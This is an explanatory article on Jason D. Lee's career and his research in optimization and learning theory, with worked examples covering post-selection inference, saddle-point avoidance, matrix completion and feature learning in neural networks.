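# Jason D. Lee: career and research in optimization and deep learning theory

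## Education, appointments, collaborators and honors

Jason D. Lee is a machine learning theorist and an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences and of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. Machine learning theorists study programs that learn from data, mainly by proving theorems about when training reaches a good solution, how many examples it needs, and why a program that fits its training data should also do well on new data. Lee came to the field from statistics. His doctoral work dealt largely with significance tests that use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it, and he turned to neural networks afterwards.

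A few concepts recur in nearly everything Lee has written. A model is a formula that turns an input into a prediction, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. The simplest case predicts y as w times x, with a single parameter w. A loss function measures how badly the model fits its data. With one example, x = 1 and y = 1, and squared error, the loss is L(w) = (w − 1)². Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its slope at the current parameter and taking a small step downhill, so that w becomes w − ηL′(w), where η is the step size. (With many parameters, the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each.) Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first two steps lead to 0.2 and 0.36, and later steps approach 1, where the loss is zero. This problem is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the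 graph. The graph is a single bowl, and small enough steps always lead toward the bottom. The same model can also be written with two parameters, predicting y as u times v times x. It can make the same predictions, but its loss, (uv − 1)², is nonconvex because it equals 0 at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1 but 1 halfway between them, at u = v = 0. Every slope is zero at that halfway point, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Neural networks multiply parameters across layers in much this way, on a far larger scale, and a good part of Lee's research is about why gradient descent still trains them successfully.

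### Career

Lee earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Duke University, where Mauro Maggioni was his adviser. He doesn't give the year on his web page, but by 2009 he had published a paper with Maggioni and Anna Little on estimating the true number of dimensions of a noisy set of data points. Another early paper, from 2010, is about data center wiring.

He then spent five years at Stanford, where he earned his doctorate in Computational and Mathematical Engineering. His thesis, *Selective Inference and Learning Mixed Graphical Models* (Lee, July 2015), was on a statistical subject, and in it he thanks his two advisers, the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Jonathan Taylor. He fitted the thesis's statistical models with a "proximal Newton" optimization algorithm that he had published in 2012 with Michael Saunders and fellow student Yuekai Sun. He was thus already working on optimization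 before the postdoctoral years that made him known for it. He also spent summers at Microsoft Research and the technology company Technicolor.

After Stanford, Lee was a postdoc at Berkeley with Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in statistics and machine learning. Lee gives no dates for the postdoc, but it was probably short, since his thesis dates from mid-2015 and his next job, at the University of Southern California (USC), began in 2016. He was an assistant professor there until 2019, according to Princeton University's *Board approves 15 new appointments to the faculty* (2019).

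Lee's department at USC was Data Sciences and Operations, but by the end of his time there his research was mostly about neural networks. In *On the Foundations of Deep Learning*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Princeton, he described the program as three linked results. Gradient descent reaches a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to the parameters can lower it. For deep networks with far more parameters than training examples, it reaches a global minimum, the lowest possible loss. The solution it finds also tends to have low error on new data. Each result needs its own assumptions, and the first two come from different lines of work, but the abstract fairly summarizes what he was trying to do in those years.

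Lee joined Princeton's electrical engineering faculty in the summer of 2019. Princeton appointed Chi Jin, a Berkeley PhD who had already written with Lee on gradient descent, in the same round. Lee spent that autumn as a member of the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in the town of Princeton that is separate from the university. The Institute's *Annual Report 2019-20* lists him as a member for the first term only, with Princeton University already as his home institution, so the membership came after the move. His web page doesn't make this order clear because it lists the Institute and his Princeton professorship together without dates.

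Lee was there for a special year on optimization, statistics and machine learning led by Sanjeev Arora, a Princeton computer scientist. The program hosted 18 members each term to explore how these older disciplines were changing in response to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The autumn participants listed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Special Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning* include Simon Du, Rong Ge, Suriya Gunasekar and Jin, who had all written papers with Lee before they arrived.

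Princeton later promoted him to associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, according to an undated faculty list from the university's theoretical machine learning group. The list does not show when he was promoted.

The dates of Lee's most recent moves are the least certain. Lee reports that he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before his present post, but he gives no dates and lists it in the same sentence as Princeton and the Institute, so it is unclear whether it followed the Princeton professorship or overlapped with it. He was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs to start at Berkeley in 2025, and Berkeley has held one of his federal grants since July 1, 2025, but neither fact establishes the day his appointment there began. Of his three faculty positions, the one at Berkeley is the first with statistics in its title.

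### Collaborators

*Preprints and Conference Publications*, the list Lee keeps on his website, shows that his coauthors changed along with his research subjects. At Stanford he wrote mainly with Sun, Taylor and Hastie. Sun was a constant collaborator, and in his thesis Lee recalls the "countless afternoons" they spent trying to understand Taylor's newest ideas. He worked with Taylor on inference after selection and with Hastie on graphical models, which describe the dependencies among many variables.

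During his postdoc at Berkeley, Lee wrote *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) with Jordan, Benjamin Recht and Max Simchowitz. He also worked with Rong Ge and Tengyu Ma on a paper about matrix completion, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a large table of numbers. He had already written a 2010 paper on large-scale optimization with Recht and Nathan Srebro, and Srebro became a regular collaborator several years later. In 2018, after the postdoc, Lee, Ge and Ma published a paper on designing a loss function that makes a small neural network easier to train.

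From his USC years onward, Lee's main collaborators have been Simon Du, Srebro, Sham Kakade and Qi Lei. Du and Lee wrote several papers on whether gradient descent can train particular kinds of neural network, including *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). With Srebro, Gunasekar and Daniel Soudry, Lee studied which parameter settings gradient descent reaches when many fit the data equally well. He worked with Kakade largely on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and with Lei largely on how a representation learned from some tasks can reduce the data needed for others. These groups overlapped, with Du, Kakade and Lei all joining Lee and Wei Hu on a 2021 paper about learning from few examples.

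At Princeton, Alex Damian and Eshaan Nichani became Lee's main collaborators on how neural networks learn useful internal features during training, and then on transformers, the network design behind current language models. He also worked there with Wenhao Zhan and Wen Sun on reinforcement learning, including the version that learns from human preferences between outputs, which developers use to shape chatbots' behavior.

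Lee has also collaborated on practical methods for language models. With Tianle Cai, Tri Dao and others, he co-authored *Medusa* (2024), a method for making language models generate text faster. His 2023 paper with Arora, Danqi Chen and others presents a way to fine-tune language models (train a finished model further for a particular use) without the usual computation of gradients.

### Honors and grants

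Lee's first major prize came in 2016, when *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, his paper with Ge and Ma, won the best student paper award at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). In 2018, work by Du, Hu and Lee on how gradient descent keeps a network's layers balanced won the best paper award at a workshop on nonconvex optimization at ICML, another large conference.

Lee became a Sloan Research Fellow in computer science in 2019, while he was still at USC. The Sloan Foundation awards these fellowships to outstanding early-career researchers and has named more than five thousand fellows since 1955. Lee also lists a 2021 Young Investigator Award from the US Office of Naval Research.

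The award that reveals most about his plans is the CAREER grant of 2022 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports faculty early in their careers. According to NSF's *CAREER: Towards a Theory of Deep Learning*, the project starts from the gap between how well deep learning works and how little theory explains about why, and it has three parts:

- The opening part concerns what the abstract calls algorithmic regularization: the tendency of a training method, or of a network's design, to favor some solutions over others without any explicit instruction to do so. Lee's team would use what it learned to design better loss functions and architectures.
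- Next comes a comparison between neural networks and kernel methods, which amount to linear models on a fixed set of features. Each network design has a corresponding kernel method. If the trained network is provably more accurate than its kernel counterpart, then the network must have gained something from learning its own features. The abstract is careful here and promises only that the comparison "may" demonstrate this.
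- The last part is representation learning, the study of how models turn raw data into a form that makes later tasks easier.

The second of these is the central one. Much of the early theory of why large networks train successfully relies on showing that they behave almost like kernel methods, so it cannot explain any advantage over those methods. Lee had contributed to both sides of the problem before he won the grant.

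The project also includes a new seminar series, workshops for secondary school teachers and work on better accommodation of disability in academia. Berkeley's part of the grant runs from July 2025 to May 2027, with an estimated total of $582,958. Lee dates the award to 2022, when he was at Princeton, so the grant seems to have moved with him.

In November 2023 Samsung Electronics named Lee one of its five AI Researchers of the Year at a forum in Suwon, South Korea. The other four were Connor Coley of MIT, Emma Pierson of Cornell, Xiang Ren of USC and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon (Semiconductor Digest, 2023). The prize is for young researchers worldwide, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supermassive AI for a Better Tomorrow* (2023), and Samsung praised Lee in particular for several outstanding papers on optimization.

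Lee lists two more honors without giving a year. He was a finalist for the Best Paper Prize for Young Researchers in Continuous Optimization, but he does not name the paper or the organization that awards the prize. Princeton also commended him for outstanding teaching in the course ECE538B.

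## Work at Stanford and as a Berkeley postdoc: inference after selection, and saddle points

### Inference after the lasso

A p-value is the probability, if the true effect were zero, of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed. The calculation assumes that the analyst decided what to test before looking at the data. But someone with thousands of candidate genes usually runs a procedure that picks out promising variables first, then computes p-values for those. One popular procedure, the lasso, fits a linear regression by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. The variables that remain tend to be those whose estimates came out large, partly through luck, so their p-values are too small. Confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value in a stated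 share of repeated experiments, fail for the same reason. Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani (2018), in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, report that ordinary 90% intervals computed after selection commonly contain the true value less than half the time.

An example with one variable shows the problem and the fix. Suppose the variable is scaled to unit length, its estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and λ is 1.5. The lasso then keeps the variable exactly when the estimate exceeds 1.5 in absolute value. If the estimate is 2.0, the ordinary two-sided p-value is about 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But the analyst tests the variable only if the lasso keeps it. When the true effect is zero, 13.4% of estimates exceed 1.5 in absolute value and 4.6% exceed 2.0, so about 34% of the estimates tested are at least this extreme. The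 p-value that accounts for selection is therefore about 0.34, well above the threshold.

In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) worked out the same correction for any number of variables. With several variables, the lasso's choice no longer depends on a single cutoff, because whether it keeps one variable depends on all the others. To handle this, they conditioned on the signs of the coefficients as well as the list of chosen variables.

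Once the variables and signs are fixed, the absolute values in the penalty become linear terms, and the lasso coefficients have an explicit formula, (XᵀX)⁻¹(Xᵀy − λs), where y is the list of responses, X holds the chosen variables and s holds their signs. The formula gives the lasso solution if each coefficient has the sign that s assigns to it and every excluded variable's inner product with the residuals (the part of y left unexplained) is smaller than λ in absolute value. Both conditions are linear inequalities in y, so the lasso selects these variables with these signs exactly when Ay ≤ b, where the analyst can compute A and b. The space of possible responses is therefore divided into regions with flat boundaries, and the lasso makes the same choice everywhere inside a region.

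The test statistic, the least-squares estimate of one coefficient in the selected model, is a weighted sum of the responses. The method splits y into the part that determines this estimate and a remainder, which are independent if the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. If the remainder is held at its observed value while the estimate varies, the responses move along a straight line. They are inside the region only when the estimate is between a lower and an upper limit, either of which can be infinite. Given the lasso's choice and the remainder, the estimate therefore follows a normal distribution truncated at those limits. The analyst tests a possible true value of the coefficient by comparing the observed estimate with this distribution instead of the full normal, and the confidence interval consists of all the values that the test would not reject.

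The result is exact at any sample size, even if the lasso selected the wrong variables. The interval is for the coefficient in the best linear approximation that uses the selected variables, so its target changes with the selection. The result requires normal errors, a known or well-estimated variance, and a λ fixed in advance. Analysts often tune λ by cross-validation on the same data, which adds another selection step. Later methods, such as the one in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025), adjust for that too.

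On a standard diabetes dataset, the lasso kept four variables. For the strong effects, the adjusted intervals that Lee and colleagues computed were almost the same as the ordinary ones. One blood measurement was significant by the ordinary calculation but not after the adjustment. It was also insignificant under data splitting, an older method that selects variables on one half of the data and tests them on the other. The intervals from data splitting were about 1.4 times as wide as the ordinary ones because it tests on only half the data.

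In his thesis, Lee extended the method, under the name Condition-on-Selection, to other ways of choosing variables that also reduce to linear inequalities. For procedures that don't reduce this way, he and Taylor developed an algorithm that requires only the ability to run them. The other half of the thesis concerns graphical models that mix continuous and categorical variables, whereas earlier methods had handled one type or the other. A link between two continuous variables takes a single parameter, while a link between two categorical ones takes a table of them, so giving every link the same penalty weight strongly favors some types of link over others. Lee and Hastie calibrated the weights so that each type of link has about the same chance of entering the model first.

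### The cost of conditioning

The lasso method loses power and often gives very wide intervals. In the one-variable example, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96. Conditioning on the estimate being above 1.5 or below −1.5 changes the interval to about −0.6 to 3.8, which seems a reasonable correction. Conditioning on the positive sign as well widens it to about −5.5 to 3.8. If the estimate had been 1.6 instead of 2.0, the lower end would be near −35. A strongly negative true effect would very rarely produce a positive estimate above the cutoff, but when it did, the estimate would usually be just above it. An estimate just above the cutoff can therefore hardly rule out such an effect.

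Lee and colleagues pointed out that intervals widen near the edge of the region. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the expected length of the interval is always infinite when the analyst conditions on both variables and signs. Any particular interval may still be short, but the 99.9th percentile of length is roughly ten times the 99th. The problem can also appear in real data. Liu and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 97 prostate patients in which least squares gave three highly significant variables. After correcting for selection, the 90% intervals for two of them included zero.

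One remedy is to condition on less. Lee and his coauthors had already shown how to avoid conditioning on the signs, but their method requires checking every possible sign pattern, about a million for 20 selected variables. Liu and colleagues noticed that inference about a variable's coefficient in the full model, which includes all variables, only requires conditioning on that variable's selection. The estimate can then lie in either of two unbounded tails, as in the version of the example that ignores the sign, and Kivaranovic and Leeb's results imply that the interval's length is bounded. This does not help with coefficients in the selected model, because their meaning depends on which other variables are in it. For those coefficients, Liu and colleagues found that even the minimum conditioning often gave intervals too wide to be useful, and they proposed letting only the strongest variables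 define the target.

Tian and Taylor took another approach in *Selective inference with a randomized response* (2015). They added random noise to the responses for the selection step, then used the original responses for inference. The noise blurs the cutoff, so even an estimate near it keeps some information about the true effect. They found that a little noise makes the selected model only slightly worse and the tests much more powerful. According to *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020), the noise also keeps interval length bounded. The drawback is that a different draw of noise can lead to different variables being selected, which changes the question being answered.

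It's not clear that noise always increases power, though. In *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, Perry and Witten (2026) study an analyst who tests a single one-sided hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05. The plain conditional method then rejects when the p-value is at most 0.0025. Their method adds noise to the p-value, and at its default setting it rejects in the same cases. It rejects a larger share of the hypotheses it tests only because it tests fewer. Adding noise to the data instead gave lower overall power than either method. The case for noise is stronger for intervals, because those made with noise were much narrower than the plain conditional ones when the true effect was small.

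The basic result has held up well despite all this. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) calls it "a major breakthrough". *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that each new selection procedure needs its own derivation, with or without noise. It favors approaches that work with standard software.

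### Gradient descent and saddle points

At Berkeley, Lee moved from studying what one can infer from a fitted model to studying whether the fitting succeeds. Gradient descent can stall at local minima and at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Theorists had long regarded saddle points as a serious obstacle, even though gradient descent usually worked in practice.

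The simplest saddle is the origin of x² − y². With step size 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. If y starts at 0.001, descent at first moves toward the saddle, since x shrinks while y stays tiny, but after about 38 steps y has reached 1 and keeps growing. Descent converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line y = 0, and a random start has zero probability of landing on that line.

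Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that the same is true in general (the COLT version is titled "Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers"). They assume that the loss has continuous second derivatives and that its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most some constant L times the distance between them. The step size is constant and below 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution, such as the normal, that gives zero probability to any set of zero volume. The saddle must be strict, meaning that the loss curves downward in some direction. Gradient descent then converges to the saddle with probability zero. If the loss has at most countably many saddles, all of them strict, and gradient descent converges, then it converges to a local minimum with probability one.

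The proof has a local part and a global part. Near the saddle, gradient descent behaves much as it does on x² − y², shrinking some directions and stretching at least one. The stable manifold theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems, then implies that the starting points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle forever all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Such a surface has zero volume, just as the line y = 0 has zero area in the plane.

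Starting points far from the saddle might still reach the surface. Any start that converges to the saddle must be on the surface after some finite number of steps, so running gradient descent backward from the surface finds all such starts. If two different points landed in the same place after one step, the distance between them would equal the step size times the difference in their gradients. A step size below 1/L rules this out because it makes that product smaller than the distance. Each step is therefore reversible, with a smooth inverse, and a smooth map takes a set of zero volume to another set of zero volume. The starts that reach the surface after any given number of steps therefore have zero volume, and so does the union of these sets over every possible number of steps.

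Gradient descent can converge to a saddle that isn't strict. In x² + y³, for example, the loss falls as y goes below zero, but the curvature in that direction is zero at the origin. From a small positive y, gradient descent approaches y = 0 but never crosses it, so about half of all nearby starts converge to the saddle. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) addresses some non-strict saddles for a continuous-time version of gradient descent.

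*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) applies the same argument to several related algorithms, including one that updates a block of coordinates at a time. Lee and his coauthors had warned that methods that search for the best step size might still get stuck at saddle points. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) shows that gradient descent with one simple search rule avoids strict saddles, but it also gives an example in which an unlucky initial step size sends a large set of starting points straight to a saddle.

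### How long the escape takes

The 2016 theorem does not limit how long gradient descent can take to escape a saddle point. This hardly matters on x² − y², where moving the start from y = 0.001 to y = 0.000001 only increases the number of steps from 38 to 76. But Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that escape can take far longer when descent passes one saddle point after another.

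While gradient descent is leaving the first saddle, its other coordinates shrink, including the one along which it must escape the second. The longer it spends at the first saddle, the closer it comes to the second, and the longer it stays there. In a chain of saddles with the same multipliers as before, 0.8 and 1.2, and with the later coordinates starting at 1, the stays would last roughly 38, 47, 103 and 230 steps. Du and colleagues built a smooth function of d variables with d such saddles along the path, and proved that gradient descent from a random point in a cube stays away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. The constants in their proof give a lower bound of about 136,000 steps for 10 variables and 69 billion for 20.

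Adding small random perturbations fixes this. In an algorithm that Chi Jin and others had published earlier that year, descent runs normally until the gradient is small, jumps to a random point within a small ball, then continues, with a minimum wait between jumps. The jump restores the escape coordinate to a reasonable size, however much it had shrunk, so escaping each saddle takes about the same time. On Du and colleagues' function, perturbed descent gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with d. In simulations with 5 and 10 variables, plain descent spent longer at each successive saddle and perturbed descent did not, as the theory predicted.

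This result partly undercut a claimed advantage of the 2016 paper, which had presented the absence of noise as a benefit because noise can slow convergence. The result is still a worst case. Du and colleagues placed the minima outside the region where descent starts, and they left open whether the slowdown would occur otherwise. They also noted that plain descent can be fast on problems with special structure. The slowdown does not require many dimensions, however. Zuo's *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (2020) constructs a slow case with only two variables.

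### Matrix completion

Escaping saddle points is useful only if the local minima are good solutions. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, proved that they are for matrix completion, the problem of recovering a d-by-d table from a small random sample of its entries. Recovery is possible if the table has low rank. Here, that means each row has a short list of r numbers, and every entry is the inner product of two of these lists. The standard method starts with a guess for the lists and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the known entries. Earlier guarantees for this method mostly needed a starting point already close to the answer. Convex alternatives also had strong guarantees, but used far more memory and time.

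The theorem requires that no row's list be too large compared with the others, because a random sample would probably miss the information if only a few entries held it. The r underlying components must also be of comparable strength. Each entry is observed independently with a probability that can shrink roughly as 1/d, so a tiny fraction of a large table is enough. The loss includes a penalty on rows that grow too large. Under these conditions, with high probability, every local minimum reproduces the whole table exactly, including the unobserved entries.

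The proof is easiest to follow when r = 1 and every entry is visible. The table is then zzᵀ for some vector z of length 1, and the guess is xxᵀ. Suppose x is a local minimum.

- The gradient is zero there, and taking its inner product with x gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴.
- The loss can't curve downward in the direction of z, which gives ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, z⟩² ≥ 1. Since ⟨x, z⟩² is at most ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² is at least 1/3, and so x is not zero and not perpendicular to z.
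- Taking the inner product of the gradient with z gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. The first factor isn't zero, so x has length 1.

Together these leave only x = z and x = −z, and both give the right table. Ge and colleagues chose this argument because every step is a sum over the table's entries. A random sample estimates such sums well, so the same steps hold approximately when most entries are missing, and a further argument makes the recovery exact. The extra penalty rules out guesses with a few huge entries, for which the sample would be unreliable.

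Simple descent is enough because an algorithm that gets past the saddles must end at a local minimum, and every local minimum is a correct answer. It therefore doesn't need a clever starting point. The original saddle point theorem doesn't fully cover this loss, however. The loss is of fourth degree, so no single constant L works everywhere, and when r is at least 2, rotating the lists leaves the loss unchanged, so saddles can form continuous families instead of being isolated. A separate paper with the same main title as the COLT version, *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), extends the theorem to both situations, provided that descent stays within a suitable region.

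Ge and colleagues also proved that any point with a nearly zero gradient and almost no downward curvature is close to a correct answer. Noisy versions of gradient descent find such points in polynomial time, so the perturbations also help with speed. For plain gradient descent, they proved only that it eventually succeeds.

The guarantee also covers only symmetric tables, such as similarities between pairs of films, in which rows and columns share the same list. A table of viewers' ratings of films needs separate lists for viewers and films, which the authors describe as a harder case. The required sample grows with high powers of the quantities in the conditions, up to the sixteenth power of the ratio between the strongest and weakest components. The theorem therefore can't guide how many ratings a company should collect, though it does explain why random starts work.

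## Work at USC and Princeton: how gradient descent trains neural networks

### Reaching zero training loss

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts the weights. The argument for matrix completion used the saddle point theorem and required every local minimum to be global and every saddle point to be strict. The same argument can't show that gradient descent trains neural networks in general, because even a three-layer network with no nonlinear functions has saddle points that aren't strict.

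In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Lee and colleagues tracked how the network's predictions change during training instead of studying the shape of the loss. They proved that if every layer has enough units, gradient descent from random starting weights almost always brings the squared error on the training data to zero. After k steps the loss is at most (1 − ηλ/2)ᵏ times its starting value, where η is the step size and λ is a positive number that depends on the training inputs and the network's design. The result holds for any labels, but the inputs must not be degenerate, which rules out duplicates, for example.

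For n training examples and H layers, and leaving out constants and the dependence on λ, the theorem requires these widths:

- A fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before, needs about n⁴ units per layer, times a factor that grows exponentially with H.
- A residual network, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it, needs about n⁴H².
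- A convolutional residual network, which applies the same weights to every patch of an image, needs a width polynomial in n, H and the number of patches.

Residual networks do better because small random deviations build up less from layer to layer. In the proof for fully connected networks, a deviation can grow by a constant factor at each layer. If that factor were 2, 50 layers would multiply the deviation by about 10¹⁵. In a residual network the factor is about 1 + 1/H, where H is the number of layers, so 50 layers multiply the deviation by only about 2.7. Du and colleagues noted that the exponential factor may come from their analysis and not from the networks themselves.

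The proof treats the errors on all the training examples as one list, e. A step of gradient descent turns e into approximately (I − ηG)e, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and G has one row and one column per example. Each entry of G is the inner product of the gradients of the network's predictions on two examples, and it measures how much correcting one prediction shifts the other.

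Suppose there are two examples, and G has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.75 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2, for the part of the error the examples share, and 0.5, for the part where they differ. With step size 0.4, each step multiplies the shared part by 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and the difference by 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Errors that start at 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.3 after one step. After ten steps they are about 0.05 and −0.05, because 11% of the difference remains but almost none of the shared part. The smallest eigenvalue therefore limits how fast the error shrinks, and training could stall if it fell to zero.

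G changes as the weights change, so its smallest eigenvalue might fall to zero during training. Making the network wide prevents this. Each entry of G sums small contributions from many random units, so it starts close to a fixed average. Each weight in a wide network also needs to move only slightly to correct the predictions. While G stays near its starting value, the errors shrink geometrically, so the weights move only a short distance in total, which keeps G near its starting value.

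### The kernel regime and its limits

The required widths are unrealistic. With 1,000 training examples, n⁴ is a trillion units per layer, before counting constants. Real networks also have far more parameters than examples, but one well-known design has about 100 times as many, counting every weight in the network. The bound was still a large improvement on the n³⁰H³⁰ that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues obtained around the same time, though the two groups made different assumptions. Du and colleagues called reaching realistic widths an important open problem.

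A more fundamental objection is that the network in this proof hardly learns how to represent its inputs. If G stays fixed, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at the random starting weights. This is called the kernel regime, and its kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues described earlier in 2018. The theorem also covers only the training error. A network that can fit arbitrary labels can fit random ones, so zero training loss can't by itself explain accuracy on new data.

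Lee took up the objection almost immediately. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem on which a network provably needs fewer examples than its own kernel. (According to Lee, they added the kernel comparison in a later version.) Each input in this problem has d coordinates, but only the first two determine the label. These are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for a positive example and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for a negative one. The rest are random signs. A network with four hidden units can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which always equals the label.

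Wei and colleagues considered a network trained to minimize its loss plus a small penalty on the squared weights. The penalty favors solutions that use a few informative units, and it lets the weights move far from where they started, so the kernel description no longer applies. The network that best minimizes this objective needs a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input coordinates, while the kernel method needs on the order of d². For 100 coordinates, that is 100 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants. The kernel method uses infinitely many random features and can't rely mainly on the few that matter without giving them enormous coefficients.

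This comparison applies to the best solution, which gradient descent still has to find. Wei and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent finds it in polynomial time, but their proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width. In a simulation with 200 training examples, the network trained with the penalty moved further from its starting weights and was more accurate on new data than the one trained without it.

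### How the first step finds the features

The next result came from Princeton, with support from Lee's NSF grant. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) analyzed the training itself. They assumed that the label is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r hidden directions among the d dimensions of the input. A kernel method doesn't benefit from this structure and needs about dᵖ examples, while a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs about d²r + drᵖ. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, again ignoring constants, the network needs 20,000 + 1,600 = 21,600 examples and the kernel method needs 100 million.

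The network's output starts at exactly zero because its units come in pairs that cancel. At that point the gradient for a unit with weights w is approximately proportional to Hw, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target function. If the target is x₁², for instance, the only nonzero entry of H is in the first row and first column, so Hw points along the first axis whatever w is. The gradient does too, apart from smaller terms. With r hidden directions, Hw always lies in the r-dimensional space they span.

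The first layer therefore needs only one large gradient step. Damian and colleagues set the weight decay, a term that shrinks the weights, so that it cancels the random starting weights and leaves only the gradient. They then train only the output layer. This stage is a kernel-like method on fixed features, but the features now lie almost entirely in r dimensions, so the number of training examples needed depends on rᵖ instead of dᵖ.

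The d² in the rate comes from having to detect the hidden directions through sampling noise. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, so the useful part of the gradient is about that size. The noise from using n examples is about √(d/n), which is smaller only when n exceeds d². The second term has an extra factor of d because both stages use the same data. Using fresh data for the second stage removes this factor and reduces the total in the example to about 20,000.

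Damian and colleagues tested the prediction with 10 input dimensions and a polynomial of degree 4 in one hidden direction. Their network learned the whole function. The neural tangent kernel and a second method with fixed random features learned only its quadratic part, which left half of the function's variance unexplained. A network can also reuse the features it has learned to fit a new polynomial in the same hidden directions, which takes about rᵖ examples, however large d is.

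All this depends on H revealing every hidden direction. For the target z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction, the second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero, so the first step does not find that direction. Damian and colleagues showed that some polynomials of this kind need about d^(p/2) examples with any gradient method of the usual type. They derived the number of examples from a formal bound heuristically, by treating random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

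### Information and generative exponents

Later work measured the difficulty of these targets more precisely, mostly for a single hidden direction. In that setting, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the label is f(z) plus noise, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction. Any reasonable f is a weighted sum of a constant and Hermite polynomials, which begin with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent of f is the lowest degree in this sum, not counting the constant. If it is 1, the label correlates with z. For f(z) = z³ − 3z it is 3, because the label has no correlation with z or z² − 1.

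When the information exponent p is greater than 2, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples, as Awano and Suzuki recount in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). For d = 100, that is 10,000 examples if p is 3 and a million if p is 4. In 2023, Lee, Damian, Nichani and Ge reduced this to about d^(p/2) by smoothing the loss, which lowers those numbers to 1,000 and 10,000. This matches the lower bound from 2022, so the question seemed settled.

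But the lower bound covers only methods that use the labels solely by averaging the label times some function of the input. Transforming the labels first can provide information that these averages miss. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of y times z is zero, but the average of y³ times z is 324. Cubing the labels thus lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomials, it is 2 if f is even, because the label then doesn't depend on the sign of z, and 1 otherwise.

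*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), by Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu, shows that an ordinary network can gain this advantage even if nobody transforms the labels. Their training method uses each batch of examples twice. The first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the labels, so the second gradient on the same examples contains higher powers of the labels. The method learns any polynomial of one hidden direction with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the degree. No method, however slow, could do much better without prior knowledge, because the hidden direction has d unknown coordinates.

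Polynomials are easier to learn than some other functions. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024), by Damian, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, Lee and Joan Bruna, introduced the generative exponent and also considered functions for which it is above 2. When this exponent is k, two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples to find the direction, although about d examples contain enough information to find it.

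Prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples needed further. Awano and Suzuki assume that earlier training has narrowed the hidden direction to a space of s dimensions, and prove that about s^(3/2) examples are enough to learn an even polynomial. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is 1,000 examples, well below d. They study this as a model of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's outputs.

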